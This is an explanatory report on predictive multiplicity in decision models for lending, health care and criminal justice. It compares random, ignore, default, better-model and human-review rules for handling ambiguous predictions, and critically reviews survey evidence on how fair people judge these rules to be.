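# How people judge random, ignore, default and human-review rules for ambiguous algorithmic predictions

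## What is an ambiguous prediction, and what can be done with one?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a released prisoner will offend again. For most of these tasks, a developer could use records of past cases to build many models that are about equally accurate but often make opposite predictions about the same person. Computer scientists call this *predictive multiplicity*, and a prediction that differs between such models is an *ambiguous prediction*.

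Someone still has to decide what happens to the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, and accuracy is no reason to prefer one model's answer to the other's. An organisation can use whichever model it built first, decide at random, use a fixed default answer, train a better model or refer the case to a human expert. Several philosophers have argued for deciding at random, but the public tends to dislike it.

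### How equally accurate models come to disagree

Building a model starts with turning a vague question into one that can be answered with data. In the lending example in *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022), "creditworthy" becomes "unlikely to default on the loan". The developer gathers past loans with known outcomes, describes each borrower by features such as income and past debts, and picks a type of model. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The developer usually holds back some records from training, tests several finished models on them and deploys the one that predicts the most outcomes correctly.

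The developer could have done nearly all of these steps differently, for example by including other features, leaving out some borrowers, choosing another type of model or starting the training from different random numbers. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts such choices by the reasoning behind them. Some are intentional, such as adding a correction to reduce bias. Others are conventional, such as using a model design because it is popular. The rest are arbitrary, and the standard example is the random seed, a number that determines the computer's "random" draws. Nobody has a reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8, yet the two can produce models that are equally accurate but wrong about different people.

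In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, the paper that introduced the term, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) use a hundred made-up cases to show how equally accurate models can disagree. Each case has two yes-or-no features, and the outcome is positive when exactly one is present. This gives four groups of 25 cases. A linear model adds up points for each feature and compares the total with a cut-off, so it cannot accept cases with either feature alone while rejecting both those with neither and those with both. At best, it gets three groups right and the fourth wrong, for a score of 75 out of 100. The wrong group can be any of the four, so there are four best models, and any two of them differ on 50 cases. Each of the hundred predictions depends on which of these models the developer picks.

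The same thing happens with real records, though less neatly. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models on COMPAS, a much-studied set of records about US defendants from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. They used the same method each time but a different random subsample of the training records. All 100 models predicted a new offence for one defendant, but they split evenly on another. The first defendant would get the same prediction whichever model was deployed. The second defendant's prediction would depend on which model happened to be used, so it would in effect be random, even though nobody had chosen to make it so.

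The formal definition is short. In the version of Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, D is a set of data, L is a measure of how badly a model errs on it (the *loss*, in the simplest case the number of wrong answers), and h1 and h2 are two models. They exhibit predictive multiplicity if

L(h1, D) ≈ L(h2, D), and h1(x) ≠ h2(x) for some person x in D.

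The wider the tolerance that "≈" allows, the more models qualify and the more predictions are ambiguous. Black and colleagues use "≈" for differences too small to matter, such as an accuracy of 97.8989 against 97.8990. Marx and colleagues typically include any model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's, because developers measure accuracy on a limited sample, and a model that comes second on that sample may well do better on new people.

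### Disagreement between models and doubt within one

Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off (0.5, for instance) turns the score into a yes or a no. A score just above the cut-off, such as 0.52, gives an uncertain yes. Ambiguous predictions often have borderline scores like this, but a prediction can also be ambiguous because equally accurate models disagree about it. One model may give an applicant 0.85 while another gives 0.40, and a loan officer who sees only the first score can't tell that the models disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which looked at tasks in medicine, lending and criminal justice, found that competing models can assign the same person substantially different risks. Meyer and colleagues, summarising that line of work, report scores that varied by more than 10% for at least 82% of cases in each of three data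 sets.

A prediction can also be uncertain without being ambiguous. If every good model gives an applicant 0.52, the prediction is uncertain, but the models all predict yes. Cooper and colleagues point out that a hundred models can agree perfectly about someone and all be wrong.

Ganesh and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from multiplicity by the models each includes. Uncertainty, in the standard statistical sense, averages over all the models the data allow, weighted by their probability. Multiplicity concerns only the models good enough for someone to deploy. Researchers call these the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime. This narrower set is the one that matters to a decision subject, because one of its models will decide the case.

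### Six rules and a thousand applicants

Meyer and colleagues surveyed the public about six rules for handling ambiguous predictions, and the rest of this report compares those six. To illustrate how they differ, suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and two models. Each model classifies 850 applicants correctly, and the two disagree about 120. Of those 120, 72 are qualified, meaning they would repay, and 48 are not.

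The answer is yes or no, so exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. They give the same answers on the other 880 applicants and have equal total scores, so each must be right on 60 of the 120 disagreements. Of those 880 applicants, both models get 790 right and 90 wrong. None of the six rules helps those 90, because the models agree on them and nothing flags their cases.

The *ignore rule* uses the model first chosen, as if the other did not exist. It gets 850 right (790 plus 60). This is standard practice, often adopted without a conscious decision, because the lender never builds a second model and so doesn't know that the 120 ambiguous predictions exist.

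The *random rule* decides each of the 120 cases by chance. A fair coin is right half the time whatever the truth about the applicant, so on average it also gets 60 right, for a total of 850. The total would typically vary by five or six either way in a single round, but randomising doesn't lower the average. This depends on the models being equally accurate. If the second model got 846 right instead of 850, the first would be right on 62 of the 120 and the second on 58, so the coin would average two fewer correct decisions than the first model. With many models, the lender could instead draw one at random. An applicant favoured by 70 of 78 models would then have a 90% chance of approval, compared with 50% from a coin.

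The *default-good rule* gives every ambiguous case the outcome that is good for the decision subject. Here all 120 get the loan, which is right for 72 of them and raises the total to 862. The *default-bad rule* refuses all 120, which is right for 48 and brings the total to 838. Default-good does better only because the example assumes that 72 of the 120 qualify; if 48 did, the two totals would be swapped. Default-bad is easy to adopt by accident. Meyer and colleagues note that engineers who design a system to abstain from doubtful cases seldom say what happens next, and a loan application on which nobody acts is in effect refused.

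Under the *human-review rule*, an expert judges the 120 files. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time gets 84 of them right, for a total of 874, the best result so far. At 60% the reviewer would only match default-good, and at 50% would do no better than the coin. The reviewer may not reach 70%, because ambiguous cases tend to be hard. Using a standard data set on income, Cooper and colleagues set aside the cases on which their models disagreed most. The error rate on those cases was close to 40%, compared with 17% for the individual models across everyone. A human might see something in the file that the models lack, or might find the same cases hard for the same reasons.

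The last option, the *better-model rule*, is to train a more complex model and use its output where the first two models disagree. The total correct is then 790 plus however many of the 120 the new model gets right. If it gets 66 right, the total is 856. There are several methods for reducing disagreement in this way, though Meyer and colleagues caution that they often add little accuracy in predictions about people.

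| Rule | Right among the 120 | Right among all 1,000 | Qualified but refused | Unqualified but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 60 | 850 | 36 | 24 |
| Random | 60 | 850 | 36 | 24 |
| Default-good | 72 | 862 | 0 | 48 |
| Default-bad | 48 | 838 | 72 | 0 |
| Human review (70% right) | 84 | 874 | 22 | 14 |
| Better model (55% right) | 66 | 856 | 32 | 22 |

The last two columns cover only the 120 and are rounded to whole people. They give averages for the random rule, and assume that the first model, the reviewer and the better model are each as reliable about qualified applicants as about unqualified ones. These columns are needed because the total doesn't show who bears the mistakes. Default-good never turns away a qualified applicant among the 120, but it makes 48 loans that will go bad. If a bad loan costs the lender five times what a good one earns, default-good is the worst of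 these rules for the lender, despite its total of 862. It can also be used only where the good outcome is not scarce. An airline cannot upgrade every passenger whom either of two models selects, which is why Meyer and colleagues left the option out of some of their scenarios.

They also left out an approach that many computer scientists favour, choosing among the equally accurate models by another standard, such as equal error rates across racial groups. Group-level definitions of fairness conflict with one another, so "choose the fairest model" is seldom a well-defined instruction. Adding a standard may also leave the ambiguity unresolved. Marx and colleagues looked for the model with the smallest racial gap in accuracy on COMPAS, and found 102 models that were still within a percentage point of the best on both overall accuracy and the racial gap.

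### Three senses of fairness

The ignore rule and the random rule have identical rows in the table, but many people would still say that one is fairer than the other. *Distributive fairness* concerns who ends up with what, while *procedural fairness* concerns how someone reached the decision, whatever the outcome. Ignoring and randomising produce the same number of mistakes of each type, so any difference in fairness between them must be procedural. The two defaults share a procedure, since both treat all 120 applicants alike, but they differ as much as possible in distribution.

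Black and colleagues describe that difference by calling a choice *arbitrary* when someone makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing there was a choice, and *random* when someone deliberately leaves it to chance. By their definitions, the ignore rule is arbitrary and the random rule is not. A lender that follows the ignore rule has no good answer when a rejected applicant asks why this model decided the case when an equally accurate one would have approved the loan. The question has some legal weight, because US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for turning people down. The result of a random draw is not much of a reason either. A large part of the philosophical dispute is about whether a deliberate lottery is a better answer than a thoughtless choice.

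*Perceived fairness* is how fair people judge a procedure or an outcome to be, which researchers measure by asking them. It can differ from actual fairness, since people may object to a fair procedure or be content with an unfair one. Their judgement may also rest on a factual mistake, such as overrating how often a human reviewer is right. Perceived fairness matters to organisations partly because people who see a model as fair also tend to trust it, according to research cited by Meyer and colleagues.

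### How common ambiguity is

In the example, 12% of applicants are ambiguous. Early estimates for real data were much higher, which did a lot to make people take the problem seriously. Marx and colleagues proposed two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer swapped the chosen model for a single competitor. On COMPAS, with linear models and a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. For decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, Meyer and colleagues put ambiguity at 69.4% of cases.

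The 44% means that for 44% of defendants, an exhaustive search through all linear models of nearly the best accuracy finds at least one that gives the other answer. No single rival model changes more than 17% of the predictions. A less thorough search finds far less ambiguity. When the same researchers trained 1,100 models with a standard package, varying its settings, they found ambiguity of 10%. Ambiguity also varies widely between data sets, from 4% to 53% across the study's eight sets of criminal-justice records. It can differ between groups too. For predictions of violent reoffending in COMPAS, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

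This is partly because predictions of reoffending are not very accurate. The best linear model on COMPAS was wrong about a third of the time. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Less accurate models can therefore disagree about more people. The lender's two models, each wrong for 15% of applicants, could have disagreed about as many as 300. Higher accuracy does not guarantee less disagreement, however. Black and colleagues observe that a more complex model may fit the data better by using a more intricate boundary between yes and no, but small changes in training can then shift that boundary and change the predictions for more people.

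*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) suggests that real models can be far from the worst case. The study used data from RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo built a pool of 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy from the records of about 17,500 releases, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random from the pool gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed for nearly 70% of people.

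The two researchers also calculated the minimum possible agreement between models. Agreement is lowest when the models spread their errors evenly over everybody, and highest when they all fail on the same people. For a large pool of models that are each wrong about 30% of the time, the minimum is roughly 58%. The RisCanvi models stayed far above their own minimum because their errors largely overlapped, even though they weighted the features quite differently. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off, so in this system ambiguity largely coincided with ordinary uncertainty.

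For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose a "lowest-risk policy", which gives each inmate the lowest score that any model in the pool produces. This is in effect a default-good rule, because one favourable model out of 78 is enough. It achieved a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on people who reoffended and people who did not) than drawing a model at random or combining the models. The reason is much the same as with the lender's 72 qualified applicants. The favourable answer was usually right, because only 29% of those released in 2019 reoffended. But the policy classed 31% of the people who reoffended as low-risk, compared with 17% for the scoring models from which the search began.

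This study's 30% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 44%, so the lower figure doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. Singh and Castillo counted disagreement within a pool of 78 models that their search happened to find, which resembles the less thorough method that gave 10% on COMPAS. They leave open whether acceptable models outside the pool would reverse more predictions. They also required every model to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, and searched for models with similar error rates across groups. Both requirements reduce the number of acceptable models, and they think this may explain some of the agreement. The evidence comes from one prison system and one family of models. It is probably better to compare pairs of models: a typical pair in Catalonia disagreed on 9% of people, close to the lender's 12%. But even by the study's own count, around 560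 of the 1,881 people released in 2019 would have received a different label from at least one of the 78 models.

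## Which rules do people prefer when two models disagree?

Meyer and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have asked the public to choose among the six rules. Their participants strongly favoured human review. The random rule was the least popular, roughly level with giving every doubtful case the bad outcome. Overall, people did not think less of an AI system when they learned that an equally good one would have decided some cases differently, although the researchers had expected them to.

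### Choosing the tasks

The researchers varied three features of the tasks, because someone might accept a coin toss for a seat upgrade but reject one for a cancer test. *Stakes* are how much a mistake matters. *Uncertainty* is high when a question has no objectively right answer, so it is usually higher for predicting how well someone will do in a job than for deciding whether an email is spam. *Framing* is whether a positive prediction brings the person a reward or a punishment.

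A task's framing is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about its stakes and uncertainty, so the researchers first surveyed 199 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated four of 18 scenarios, then ranked the four by stakes and by uncertainty. The researchers combined the ratings and rankings into two scores per scenario, on scales where 0 is the average. They dropped three scenarios that people found unclear or unrealistic, including college admissions, and chose eight of the remaining 15, leaving out loan approval.

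| Task | Stakes | Uncertainty | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a preventive care plan | High (0.42) | High (0.91) | Reward |
| Putting an employee on probation | High (0.72) | High (1.12) | Punishment |
| Finding tumours in CT scans | High (1.61) | Low (−1.37) | Reward |
| Choosing whom to audit for tax fraud | High (0.44) | Low (−1.34) | Punishment |
| Airline seat upgrade | Low (−1.94) | High (1.18) | Reward |
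| Rebooking passengers from an overfull flight | Low (−0.27) | High (0.50) | Punishment |
| Early access to an app with discounts | Low (−1.58) | Low (−0.21) | Reward |
| Removing fake online reviews | Low (−1.26) | Low (−0.16) | Punishment |

"High" and "low" mean above or below the median of the 18 scenarios. Each combination of features has only one task, so a feature's effect is hard to separate from the peculiarities of the tasks that have it. The uncertainty labels are also coarse. App access and fake reviews count as low-uncertainty, but their scores are only just below the median of about −0.09 and far from those for tumours and tax audits.

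### What participants read and answered

The main survey, also on Prolific, drew 367 responses. The researchers analysed 358 after removing people who failed attention or comprehension checks. The participants were 59% women and had an average age of 36. Each participant saw one task, so between 43 and 46 people judged each task. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

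The survey began with a short lesson in which participants saw two AI systems sort pictures of cats and dogs. Each system got four out of five right but got a different picture wrong, and the text explained that this is common. Participants then had two attempts at a multiple-choice question about what "model multiplicity" means.

People assigned to tumour detection next read that a hospital plans to use AI to examine CT scans, that patients will get further tests only if the AI finds signs of a tumour, and that doctors can override it. They also read that the hospital checks the AI by comparing its choices with those of doctors, and that "the AI and the doctors agree most of the time". They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the AI would make good decisions, that it would make fair ones, that using it in this situation was appropriate, and that they would feel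 comfortable if it made a decision about them.

The researchers then revealed a second AI that matched the human experts as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with it. Participants wrote in their own words how the organisation should decide when the two disagreed. Afterwards, they rated the four statements again without seeing their earlier answers.

Participants then read descriptions of five or six rules, with a reminder that each applied only when the two AIs disagreed. They made eight choices, each between two options. Each option combined a rule with either no added burden or a small one, such as paying $5 more for an airline ticket or waiting 15 minutes longer to see the doctor. Both the rule and the burden were drawn at random. For example, a participant might choose between a random decision at no extra charge and an employee's decision for $5 more.

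Researchers call this a *conjoint* experiment. Its basic result is the *marginal mean*, the share of comparisons containing a given option in which participants chose that option. A value of 0.5 means indifference. Because costs were assigned at random, each rule appeared with and without a cost about equally often, so its marginal mean reflects the rule rather than the cost.

### One clear favourite

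| Rule | Marginal mean |
|---|---|
| Human review | 0.795 |
| Better model | about 0.60 |
| Default-good | about 0.58 |
| Ignore | about 0.42 |
| Default-bad | about 0.33 |
| Random | 0.279 |

Meyer and colleagues give exact figures only for the top and bottom rows. The others can be calculated by subtraction, using the gaps between rules listed in an appendix. For instance, human review beat the better model by 0.188, which puts the better model at 0.607, and the random rule trailed it by 0.323, which puts it at 0.602. The six figures average 0.50, as they should when every comparison has one winner and one loser.

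Human review won about four comparisons in five. It led the better model by as much as the better model led the ignore rule. The researchers had predicted that human review would come first and random last. Human review did beat every other rule, but the evidence that random came last is weaker. The random rule finished 0.049 behind default-bad (p = 0.059), which means that if people liked the two equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the two rules tie for last place.

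The gap between the random and ignore rules is much clearer, at 0.136 (p < 0.0001). It is also more puzzling, because the two rules make the same number of mistakes of each kind in the lender's example. Meyer and colleagues observe that the rules are mathematically equivalent for someone who encounters the system once. They suggest that people may be imagining repeated encounters, or may value the predictability and accountability of a fixed model.

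The ignore rule also did poorly. The researchers call this their most important finding, since ignoring other models is standard practice in machine learning. But a rule's marginal mean depends on the alternatives offered, and the ignore rule scored low mostly because participants could often pick a human expert or a better model instead. A lender with no staff to review files and no better model to train would be choosing among ignore, random and the two defaults, and the ignore rule's mean of 0.42 is middling among those four. The study therefore supports the claim that people want something better than one arbitrary model more firmly than the claim that they reject the use of one model.

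Default-good's score of 0.58 needs a similar caution, because the researchers included the rule only in tasks where the organisation could give everyone in doubt the good outcome. Scarcity matters for the random rule too, since lotteries are most familiar as a way of sharing out something scarce, and few of the eight tasks involve anything scarce. The random rule's 0.279 is an average that includes both the seat upgrade and the CT scan. Many people who like lotteries would still oppose letting chance decide whether a patient who may have cancer gets further tests.

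People cared less about costs than about which rule was used. Options without a cost beat options with one by 0.225, less than half the gap between human review and random. For decisions about tumours, care plans and job probation, the cost made no statistically significant difference. This shows that people will accept a longer wait to get the rule they want, but the researchers deliberately made the costs no more than an annoyance. Paying experts to review every ambiguous case would be far more expensive. If as many cases were ambiguous as the 44% that Marx and colleagues found on COMPAS, reviewing them all would wipe out much of the saving from using a model. Meyer and colleagues suggest using a better model to reduce the number of ambiguous cases and sending the rest to a human. They are optimistic that people would find this fair, because participants liked both approaches, but they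 didn't offer participants the combination.

### Stakes, rewards and punishments

Human review was more popular when the stakes were high, at about 0.84 against 0.75, a difference of 0.097. This was the only one of four predictions about stakes to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The random and ignore rules were somewhat less popular in high-stakes tasks, by 0.079 and 0.089, but neither difference remained significant after the correction. Default-bad had a large drop of 0.166 when the stakes were high, but the researchers found this by exploring the data and hadn't predicted it.

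The wording of the scenarios makes the effect of stakes hard to interpret. All four high-stakes scenarios mention a human check. Doctors can override the AI in the two medical ones, a human review must go badly before an employee on probation is demoted or fired, and a human investigation must confirm tax fraud before anyone faces a penalty. The low-stakes scenarios mention no such check, and in most of them the AI's decision is final. So the people who favoured human review most had just read about humans checking the AI, which may have given them the idea. It could also have reduced their support for human review, since a patient whose doctor can already override the AI has less need of an extra review. The experiment can't separate these two effects from each other or from the effect of the stakes.

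People clearly liked default-good more when the good outcome was a reward than when it was escape from a punishment. The appendix misprints the size of this difference as 0.016, with a standard error of 0.040 and a t-value of 3.965. A t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, which would be 0.4 with these figures. A difference of about 0.16 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

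Two exploratory results on framing say more about the random rule than its overall score does. It did better in reward tasks than in punishment tasks by 0.108, while default-bad did worse in reward tasks by 0.183. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that the tie for last place is an average of two quite different situations:

| Rule | Reward tasks (estimate) | Punishment tasks (estimate) |
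|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Default-bad | 0.24 | 0.42 |

When a benefit was at issue, people seem to have preferred drawing lots to refusing everyone, but when a penalty was at issue, they seem to have preferred imposing it on everyone in doubt to drawing lots. This preference about penalties is less harsh than it sounds because the penalties were mild or reversible. An audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time but brings no fine, and someone whose review is deleted can post it again. Both preferences are estimated from unplanned comparisons and need a proper test. If they hold up, chance is the least popular rule for punishments but not for rewards, although even for rewards it lost about two in three comparisons.

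The researchers also expected people to accept chance more readily where a question has no objectively right answer. They found no sign of this (a difference of 0.010, p = 0.76), but the test was weak because two of the four "low-uncertainty" tasks were barely below the median. If the result holds up, it would disappoint defenders of lotteries, who might hope that people will accept chance once they see that no better answer exists.

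Meyer and colleagues report that the random rule did comparatively well for tax audits, an exception to the pattern for high-stakes tasks. They guess that audits already feel random and impersonal to most taxpayers, whereas patients and employees usually know their doctor or manager and expect to be able to argue with them. One exception among only four high-stakes tasks is a lot, and whether people have a personal relationship with the decision-maker may matter as much as the stakes do.

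Differences between groups were small. Education and experience with AI made no significant difference to which rules people chose. Women liked the random rule slightly more than men did (by 0.070). Men leaned towards the better model, as did people under 35, while older participants leaned towards default-good. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

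### What people suggested before seeing the rules

Participants answered the open question before they had seen any rules, which reduces the worry that they picked an option only because it was offered. Of the 358 participants, 244 suggested that a human should decide. Twenty-one suggested the good outcome by default, 19 keeping the original model, 17 a specific rule of their own, 14 a better model, 10 chance and 9 the bad outcome by default. Six would have asked the person concerned, for example whether a passenger minded taking another flight. Most of the remaining answers were too unclear to classify.

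The share who wanted a human ranged from 38 of 45 for tumour detection to 22 of 46 for the seat upgrade. People mentioned chance five times for the upgrade, twice for the overfull flight, twice for tax audits, once for the app and never for the other tasks. Seven of these ten mentions came from the two airline tasks, the ones most obviously about limited seats. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some people think of a lottery unprompted when something is scarce.

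A low count in the open answers is weak evidence that people dislike a rule. Only 14 people suggested a better model, yet that rule won 60% of its comparisons when it was offered. The open answers measure what comes to mind, and many people may not think of a lottery as a way to settle a disagreement between two models. The high count for human review is better evidence that people like it, because it agrees with the choices they made later.

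However, it has its own weakness. Every scenario described the AI as good *because* it usually agreed with human experts, and the researchers introduced the second AI in the same way. They reasonably wanted to avoid focusing people on a particular accuracy figure, and some of the tasks have no accepted truth to measure accuracy against. But this description makes the human expert the standard of correctness. If a good AI is one that agrees with doctors, and two good AIs disagree, the obvious choice is to ask a doctor, whose answer is right by definition.

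In the lender's example, the correct answer depends on whether the applicant repays, and the reviewer got 84 of the 120 ambiguous cases right. If the reviewer's decision defined the correct answer, the reviewer would get all 120 right, and no other rule could match that accuracy. A participant who accepted the scenario as described and cared only about accuracy would have chosen human review every time.

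A fairer test would validate both AIs against later outcomes, such as biopsy results or loan repayment, and tell participants how often the experts are wrong. People would probably still prefer human review, given the research Meyer and colleagues cite on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer a human decision-maker even when an algorithm generally does better. But the margin might be much smaller than 0.795 to 0.279. Whether human reviewers deserve this preference is a separate question. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tests part of it by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores a college admissions reviewer sees.

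### Preferring a rule and thinking it fair

In the eight choices, participants said which option they preferred but never rated how fair any of the rules was. Meyer and colleagues nonetheless treat the choices as judgements of fairness, for example when they conclude that choosing a single model without exploring the alternatives "is viewed as unfair". But a patient might think a lottery is fair and still want a doctor to look at the scan, because they believe a doctor is more likely to find the tumour. Preferences can also reflect the hope of being able to appeal or a general distrust of computers. The study measured preferences, so it is only indirect evidence of how fair people think the rules are.

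The researchers' descriptions of the rules probably didn't help the random one. Their summary of the options describes it as "Choose the outcome randomly", and their example of a choice screen has only "Choose randomly". Participants read versions adapted to their task, but the summary mentions neither odds nor any reason for using chance, such as the fact that a coin toss makes no more mistakes on average than sticking with the first model. By contrast, the researchers used the word "expert" for human review, and for the better-model rule they offered a more complex model with no caveat about its accuracy.

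The brief wording also doesn't specify what kind of lottery people were rejecting, which could be a coin toss or a draw among many models. For now, the 0.279 result applies only to unexplained randomness compared with an expert. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people might be comfortable with chance if they knew more about how it worked, and recommend experiments that vary the amount of detail.

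### Why the fairness ratings did not fall

The four statements that participants rated twice are about the fairness of the AI system, not the rules. Computer scientists and philosophers had argued that multiplicity threatens fairness, so the researchers predicted lower ratings the second time. The average didn't drop (p = 0.703), nor did it depend on stakes, framing or uncertainty, and two other statistical methods gave the same result. The average moved by less than a hundredth of a point on a scale from −3 to 3, so the lack of statistical significance isn't just a result of the study being too small.

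Stakes, by comparison, made a large difference to how people rated the AI before the second AI appeared. Low-stakes tasks averaged 0.79 and high-stakes tasks 0.05. The seat upgrade scored highest, at 1.01, and job probation lowest, at −0.38. People evidently cared a great deal about what the AI was used for, but by this measure they hardly cared whether another AI would have decided differently.

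The average stayed flat because two shifts cancelled out. Ratings of the AI's decisions as good and fair fell by 0.122 per statement, while ratings of its use as appropriate and comfortable rose by 0.131. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the difference between the two pairs is statistically strong (p = 0.0001). The fall is easy to understand, since two AIs that disagree can't both be right. The rise is odd, because learning that a hospital's AI is one of several that would give different answers doesn't seem like a reason to become more comfortable with it.

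The order of the questions may explain the rise in ratings. Just before rating the AI again, participants wrote down how the organisation should handle disagreements, and most wrote that a human should decide. Many may then have pictured an AI that refers hard cases to a doctor, which is more reassuring than the AI they first rated. No control group rated the AI twice without hearing about the second AI, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed anyway.

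Another problem is that the lesson with the cats and dogs taught every participant, before the first rating, that equally good models often make different mistakes. Some may have already marked the AI down for this in their first rating. The first ratings therefore come from people who knew that multiplicity was common, and the second from the same people a few minutes later, when they also knew that it affected the hospital or airline in question. Neither set shows how people rate the AI when they don't know about multiplicity.

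The statements also miss part of what worries the philosophers, which is the lack of any reason to use one model over another that is equally accurate. Meyer and colleagues classify the statements about appropriateness and comfort as procedural, but someone can think it appropriate for a bank to use AI and still object to how it picked one model out of many. None of the four statements covers that choice, and participants never learned that their own result depended on it. The researchers expect that ratings would fall if people were told that a second model would have reversed the AI's decision about them, and this seems likely.

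Meyer and colleagues offer three readings of the null result: the experts are wrong about the danger, the public doesn't understand the technology well enough to see the danger, or the survey failed to capture what people think. The study's design problems make the third reading at least as plausible as the others. People's strong preferences among the rules also suggest that they care how an organisation handles disagreement, though they can care which rule it uses without thinking the original AI unfair.

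Later accounts have tended to omit these distinctions. UC San Diego's news item *When the Stakes Are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?* (2025) opens by saying that new research says machine learning models are not fair. The survey could not have shown that, since it measured people's opinions, and their opinions on fairness hardly changed. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), a technical paper on sets of equally accurate models, cites the survey for the claim that people "routinely perceive" arbitrariness at the level of individuals "as fundamentally unfair". The survey's nearest support for this claim is the small fall in ratings of the AI's decisions and the unpopularity of the ignore rule.

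No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the ranking of the six rules rests on one sample of US adults answering hypothetical questions. The closest recent experiment is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), which also asks people to choose between two randomly assembled options. In some options an AI decides alone, while in others it screens applicants for a human or only advises one. The options also differ in whether applicants can request a human evaluation from the start or a human review after rejection, whether they get an explanation, and whether an independent body audits the system for bias. None of the options involves disagreeing models or a random decision, so the experiment can test how much job seekers value human involvement but not where they would rank a lottery.

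## Does human review make the decision less arbitrary?

Participants in the survey by Meyer and colleagues chose human review in about four out of five comparisons, but the researchers didn't ask what they expected the reviewer to do. A rejected loan applicant might hope a reviewer will notice information the models lack, such as a new job. The applicant might also want to explain their situation, hear the reasons, know who is responsible or have a way to appeal. A bank can offer most of these even if software makes every decision, and giving all the ambiguous cases to an employee doesn't guarantee any of them.

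Even a reviewer who does all this may not make the decision less arbitrary. If one employee would approve the loan and another would refuse it, the result still depends on who reviews the application, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

### What people want from a reviewer

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tried to separate some of these expectations. Their 267 participants read about a bank that had rejected Kim's online loan application. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether Kim could contest it and whether a human oversaw the process. The oversight was close to the human-review rule, because an employee checked a case only when the algorithm's confidence was low.

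Explanations made people rate the bank's communication as much fairer, and a right to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as much fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed (p = 0.95). In a Bayesian test, the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. There were slight signs that oversight made the process look less consistent and more biased, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

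Kim's right to contest the decision took one of two forms. Kim could either object and send new information to the same system, or have a different human make a fresh decision from the original information. Both forms raised ratings of procedural fairness by about the same amount (p = 0.45), so people seem to have valued the chance to appeal more than having a human decide the appeal. They still felt that Kim had little say under either form. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.84 to −0.81 with the first form and to −0.65 with the second.

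This is hard to reconcile with the popularity of human review in the earlier survey, especially since 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement in their comments. One likely reason is that each participant saw only one version of the bank's process, while Meyer and colleagues showed people two options side by side. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a study by Nagtegaal similarly found that people preferred a human-algorithm combination for complex tasks only when they saw it next to the alternative. It was also unclear from the bank's description whether any employee had looked at Kim's file.

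In the 2025 study, the human had a larger role. Its 223 participants read about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's output automatically triggered a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant considered the output and decided whether to send one. Participants rated the version with the civil servant higher in ability, benevolence and integrity, and rated its process as fairer by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived ability and integrity statistically accounted for the gain in fairness. However, participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so a general liking for the civil servant could have raised every rating.

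Yurrita and co-authors interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Interviewees asked for help understanding and contesting decisions, and for clarity about who was responsible. A reviewer who silently approves or rejects a file provides none of these.

Giving reasons for automated decisions can narrow the gap in perceived fairness between them and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge decisions about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admission. Participants thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones. Some were given reasons specific to the case, either the facts that had led to the decision or what would have had to be different for it to go the other way. These reasons raised ratings for both kinds of decision, but more for the automated ones, and in some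 cases they effectively closed the gap.

Giving applicants a reason is an incomplete remedy when predictions are ambiguous. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that high debts led its model to reject the application, and the applicant may find the decision fairer. But the reason does not explain why the decision came from that model rather than another.

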